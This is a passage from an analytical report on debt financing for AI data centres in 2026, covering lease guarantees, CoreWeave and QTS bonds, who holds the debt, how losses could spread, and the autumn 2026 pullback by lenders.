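The limit on rent claims and the court order that keeps creditors away from a bankrupt tenant normally don't protect a solvent guarantor. If a rich company had guaranteed the whole $898 million in the example, the vehicle could demand that sum from the company and leave it to try to recover the money from the tenant. Lenders' lawyers therefore make sure the guarantee says that it remains in force if the lease is rejected.

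A guarantee from the tenant's own parent is worth much less in a bankruptcy, because parent and tenant usually file together. Most American courts then apply the same limit to the landlord's claim against the parent. CoreWeave's guarantees to Applied Digital have this weakness, as would Oracle's guarantee of its subsidiary's rent in Michigan. The landlord can file one limited claim against the subsidiary and another against the parent, which may increase what it recovers, though it cannot collect more than it is owed.

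Under a cross-default clause, a default on one debt counts as a default on another. A weaker version, cross-acceleration, takes effect only if the first group of lenders demands early repayment. These clauses stop one group of lenders from being repaid while the others wait, but they can also turn a small missed payment into a demand for everything a company owes.

CoreWeave borrows through separate vehicles, which limits how far trouble at the parent spreads to them. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*, an investor's analysis of one of its GPU loans, examines a clause that protects lenders if the borrower's position worsens sharply. The clause covers only the vehicle and its subsidiaries, so distress at the parent counts only if it harms them. Trouble can spread more easily from a vehicle to the parent. CoreWeave guarantees DDTL 5.0, so if the borrowing vehicle failed to pay, its lenders could turn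 to the parent. If the parent could not pay them, it would soon be in default to its bondholders as well.

Core Scientific's $3.3 billion bond depends on CoreWeave's rent from sites in four states. If each site has its own lease, a bankrupt CoreWeave could keep the best sites and reject the rest, leaving less rent to support the same debt. If one master lease covers every site, CoreWeave would generally have to keep them all or give them all up. A landlord with some weak sites would therefore prefer a master lease, unless market rents had fallen so far that CoreWeave would give up the good sites to get out of the bad ones.

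## Who would bear the losses, and how far could they spread?

If CoreWeave went bankrupt and gave up its worst leases, the landlords' owners would lose money first, then the investors who lent against the buildings. Those investors include life insurers, pension funds and bond funds, so some of the losses would fall on people with no other connection to AI. Regulators know roughly how much AI companies have borrowed, but much less about who would lose money if they could not pay.

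### Who holds the debt

The Federal Reserve estimates that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing, its term for AI infrastructure, exceeds $1.1 trillion. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that such borrowing made up about 31 per cent of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. Anyone who owns an ordinary corporate bond fund therefore probably lends to the AI industry, though mostly to its strongest companies.

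The riskier debt belongs to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds, often listed on a stock exchange, that lend to smaller firms) and other private lenders. Published figures cover only some of their holdings.

High-yield funds are the natural buyers of single-tenant data-centre bonds. The 20 bonds on Morgan Stanley's list total $45.6 billion. The whole high-yield market is worth about $2 trillion, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026). If all 20 bonds defaulted and investors recovered half their money, they would lose about $23 billion, a little over 1 per cent of the market. A fund with much of its money in these bonds would lose a far larger share.

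Private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies by the start of 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues found that about a fifth of the funds had made such loans, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the average fund's lending. If that average includes funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI companies have about a quarter of their lending in AI on average. If half of the AI loans defaulted and lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the average fund would lose 1.5 per cent of its loans, but the average fund that lends to AI companies would lose 7.5 per cent. The figures come from a database that sorts companies into groups such as AI, big data and cloud technology, so they include software companies and may miss loans to vehicles that own data-centre buildings.

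The holdings of life insurers and pension funds are harder to count. They buy long-dated bonds and private placements directly, and together with university endowments they supply most of the money in private credit funds. The economist Barry Eichengreen writes in *After the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) that private credit firms are also buying insurers and can then fill the insurers' portfolios with loans. The FSB warns that such ownership can create pockets of risk that are hard to detect. It also notes that small, lesser-known agencies rate some private loans, and that these ratings may attract insurers because insurance regulators rely on them.

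The data are weakest for the investors who expect to hold debt the longest. The Federal Reserve counted $680 billion issued by October, including public bonds and Rule 144A bonds. EconoTimes reports that this count leaves out private placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, the traditional way to borrow from life insurers.

### How a bank can lend to AI without knowing it

Banks lend directly to data-centre vehicles, and those loans are part of the nearly $1 trillion of AI exposure that the Federal Reserve found at the largest American banks. Banks also lend to private credit funds, which lend the money on. Eichengreen points out that a bank can therefore lose money on AI even if it never lends to an AI company.

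The FSB counted about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, including money the funds had not yet drawn. Commercial data suggest the total could be more than twice that. The FSB says either figure is small compared with the banks' capital. Its definition of private credit covers loans to medium-sized companies, so the total excludes most lending to data-centre vehicles.

Suppose a private credit fund buys all $1,020 million of the hypothetical 100 MW data centre's debt, using $510 million from its own investors and $510 million from a bank. The building cost $1,200 million, and its owner put in the other $180 million. If the tenant fails, the fund recovers only what the building is worth. The bank has the first claim on that money, so it gets its $510 million back if the building is worth at least that much.

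| Fall in the building's value | Owner loses | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $180 million | nothing | nothing |
| 30% | $180 million | $180 million (35%) | nothing |
| 50% | $180 million | $420 million (82%) | nothing |
| 70% | $180 million | $510 million (all) | $150 million |

The fund's borrowing doubles its investors' percentage losses, while the bank loses nothing until the building has lost more than half its value. A real fund also holds many loans, so the bank would normally lose money only if many failed together. That could happen if the fund had lent mainly to data centres that depend on the same few tenants.

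The project and the fund have both borrowed, and sometimes the fund's own investors have too. The FSB calls this layering of debt. Each lender may think its own loan is cautious without knowing how much debt the others have added.

### Three ways for trouble to spread

In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, named three possible channels through which losses could spread. Its analysis, which Insurance Journal attributes to Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, covered vehicles like Meta's at Hyperion, where a technology company's lease or guarantee supports another company's debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) treats such promises as "shadow borrowing" because they are much like debt but mostly stay off the technology company's balance sheet.

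**Refinancing.** A vehicle may be unable to replace its debt when it matures, even if its tenant is still paying. The bonds for Lake Mariner, Abernathy, Ellendale and the Richmond site total about $9.6 billion and mature in 2030 or 2031. A QTS bond sold in August 2026 adds $3.9 billion. Rent will have repaid some of this debt by then, but most of the borrowers will need new loans within about two years of one another. A bad year for AI in that period would affect all of them.

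Borrowers with shorter loans have to refinance sooner. Core Scientific, which rents sites in four states to CoreWeave, has used a 364-day bridge loan. Banks often set the term just under a year because capital rules have traditionally treated shorter commitments more leniently. The borrower then has less than a year to find long-term money, so a few bad months in the bond market can matter more to it than the quality of its lease. The bank could also be left with a loan that it expected bond investors to repay. Banks have already had trouble selling on debt for Oracle's New Mexico campus, and held more of the $18 billion loan than they had planned.

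Private credit tends to be plentiful in good times and scarce in bad ones, a pattern the BIS paper calls procyclical. Most private credit funds lock up their investors' money for years, so they don't have to sell loans in a panic, but the FSB reports that more of them now let investors withdraw. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve found in November that the prices of business development companies had fallen, that funds were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving than arriving. Limiting withdrawals spares a fund from selling its loans cheaply, but a fund that is losing investors has little to lend to new data centres.

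**Guarantees.** A technology company may have to pay on its guarantees just when its own business is weak. EconoTimes reports that chip makers, besides backing rent, sometimes guarantee the value of GPUs used as collateral, which helps weaker customers borrow to buy them. If GPU prices fell sharply, the chip maker would have to compensate the lenders while selling fewer chips.

The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt. The Federal Reserve's figures for seven large companies give a similar total, with roughly $800 billion of debt and $3 trillion of other commitments. Any plausible loss would be much smaller, because a company that has promised to buy computing for ten years would get the computing for its money, and most guarantors never have to pay.

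Guarantees can also limit how far a crisis spreads, because they move losses from weak companies to some of the richest in the world. Google could pay the $3.2 billion it has promised at Lake Mariner out of its ordinary income. Lenders would still bear losses if a guarantor could not pay or if the guarantee did not apply. Google's guarantee, for example, does not apply until a lease begins.

### How lending changed in autumn 2026

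Lenders pulled back in September. Morgan Stanley counted about $23 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide that month, down 80 per cent from $113 billion in June. No AI company sold investment-grade bonds in the US market in September, according to 高's *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. About $10 billion of high-yield bonds from SoftBank and a £4.25 billion sale by Amazon made up roughly two-thirds of the month's total. Very little of the remaining money could have gone to developers.

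Morgan Stanley called this a pause. It said that companies had borrowed heavily earlier in the year, that permits and power connections were delaying new sites, and that rising interest rates meant some project deals needed new terms. Total issuance for the first nine months had still reached $466 billion, more than twice the $216 billion for all of 2025. Morgan Stanley was one of four banks that marketed QTS's August bond to investors, so it has an interest in this market, but its point about earlier borrowing is convincing. Six of the largest companies had already borrowed about $254 billion, so a quiet month after the summer was likely anyway.

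Interest rates are a weaker explanation, because they affect every borrower. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors were bidding keenly for the bonds of banks and industrial companies but were cautious about AI bonds. Credit strategists told Baird-Remba (2026), in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite*, that AI companies gave little warning of bond sales that will continue for years. A fund manager who buys one large AI bond may have no room in the portfolio for the next, even if it is sound.

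CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner, made concessions in September to finance its data centre for Meta. These could have included a higher interest rate, a price below face value or stricter covenants. The Information took the deal as a sign that bond markets were getting tougher for lower-rated borrowers. Meta's credit had not collapsed, so investors probably wanted compensation for the risk that CleanSpark would not finish the building, or for taking on more AI debt.

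QTS, Blackstone's data-centre developer, found plenty of buyers in August but too few in November. Its $3.9 billion August bond for a Microsoft-linked site in Georgia drew about $23 billion of orders, nearly six times the amount on offer. Investment-grade bonds averaged 3.8 times that year. But QTS had to pay 7.228 per cent, close to what junk-rated companies paid, according to 鲍's *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. Heavy demand at that yield shows that investors would lend against the site if the return was high enough.

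In November QTS planned to borrow $800 million through a private sale but borrowed only about $300 million. Some investors thought the yield was too low, while others had already reached their limit on QTS debt, 赵 reports. Blackstone, which owns QTS, would not offer a much higher yield, because investors would have used it as a reference when pricing debt from Blackstone's other companies.

A developer can set up a separate company for every campus, but this does not get around the holding limits, because a careful lender adds up what it has lent to the whole group. If an insurer will hold no more than $500 million of QTS debt, creating a tenth QTS vehicle does not raise that limit. Developers can find new buyers for their debt, as the hyperscalers have done by borrowing in sterling, yen and Australian dollars, or pay existing buyers more.

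Blackstone could also accept a sale cut to $300 million because it has other sources of money, and the cut is no evidence that QTS is short of cash. Many developers lack that choice, and a former bitcoin miner with a half-finished building might have had to pay whatever investors asked.

Borrowing appears to have picked up later in the autumn. A late-November EconoTimes estimate puts AI-related issuance for 2026 at $599 billion. If that estimate is comparable with Morgan Stanley's, lenders supplied about $133 billion in October and November, or $66 billion a month, nearly three times the September figure but well below the June peak. CoreWeave's secured loan in December attracted about twice the orders it needed, although its unsecured bonds were trading at distressed prices in October. Lenders are evidently still lending but have become more selective.

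### Would the losses stay contained?

Losses might stay contained, partly because the strongest tenants have little debt relative to their earnings. Morgan Stanley puts the combined debt of the highest-rated hyperscalers at 1.3 times a year's earnings, with a typical credit rating of AA−. They could pay rent on half-empty buildings for years. Tenants have also signed long contracts for computing they still want, and lenders to a failed special-purpose vehicle generally have no claim on other vehicles. The Federal Reserve describes the banking system as sound and resilient, with capital close to record levels, and tests the largest banks' exposures each year.

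Separate vehicles give less protection when they share a tenant. CoreWeave, Fluidstack (with Google's backing) and Nvidia stand behind $34.4 billion, or about three-quarters, of the $45.6 billion of bonds on Morgan Stanley's list. Google and Nvidia can easily afford the sums they have promised, so CoreWeave's 31 per cent share is more worrying. If CoreWeave failed, seven bonds for buildings with six different developers would be in trouble at the same time, and the vehicles' legal separation would not help them find new tenants.

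Owners also put in little equity, 5–15 per cent of the cost for the newest bonds, and a loan against chips can exceed their resale value within two years. Neither weakness is obvious while computing is in short supply, because rents stay high and old chips stay in use. A lasting surplus would reveal both weaknesses in all these deals at the same time.

Eichengreen sees echoes of 2007–08 in the return of securitisation, special-purpose vehicles and tranching, which divides a pool of debt into layers that take losses in a fixed order. He warns that too little is known about the risks and owners of the middle layer, called mezzanine, which loses money after the lowest layer is gone. The comparison fits only part of the market. Morgan Stanley expects data-centre ABS and CMBS sales of $25–30 billion in 2026, a small fraction of all AI borrowing, and most single-site bonds have just one layer.

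The length of the debt is a bigger difference from 2007. Many vehicles then paid for long-term mortgages with loans that lasted only weeks, and collapsed when lenders stopped renewing those loans. Most data-centre vehicles have borrowed for five years or more, and an insurer that plans to hold a bond until 2049 does not have to sell it when the price falls. The danger is greatest where lenders or investors can demand money quickly, as with bridge loans, SoftBank's loans against shares, and funds that allow withdrawals, including ordinary bond funds. Morgan Stanley calculated in early October that investment-grade bonds had lost 3 per cent since January, and warned that investors might respond by withdrawing large sums from mutual funds.

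How far losses could spread also depends on the size of the boom. Aldasoro and colleagues put American investment in data centres and chip factories at about 1 per cent of GDP in mid-2025, roughly half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom of the 1990s. They described the risks to financial stability as moderate. Their investment figure is already out of date, because capital spending at the four largest hyperscalers rose by 84 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If all the AI investment they counted had grown at that rate, it would now be close to the dot-com figure. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve said in November that AI investment might soon be growing faster than telecoms investment did in the 1990s.

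Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average in the year after an investment boom ended. The dot-com boom was followed by the largest slowdown of the booms they studied, even though it was small relative to GDP. A collapse in AI shares could do more harm than defaults on data-centre debt, because households would feel poorer and spend less. Eichengreen agrees that falling shares would hurt consumption, but finds that banks and insurers own little AI equity and thinks the borrowing is the greater threat to the financial system.

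Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said on 1 October that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, though regulators needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Governor Michael Barr warned in November that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who cannot tell which funds hold bad loans may withdraw from all of them. The two views are compatible, because a market can be too small to threaten the banks today and still be too opaque for anyone to be sure of that.

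In September and October the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 market professionals to name the main threats to financial stability, and 87 per cent named AI, up from 50 per cent in the spring. Their answers covered high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as complicated financing, so the figure is a poor measure of concern about data-centre debt alone.

The missing information is mostly about who has lent to whom. A regulator would need to know which insurers and funds own each vehicle's debt, how much those funds have borrowed from banks, which tenants owe the rent and who guarantees it. The FSB is considering ways to improve data on private credit, and Federal Reserve staff have begun modelling scenarios ranging from an AI growth boom to a disappointment. The Bank of England is running an exercise on how private markets would cope with a severe shock and plans to publish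 the full results in the second quarter of 2027.
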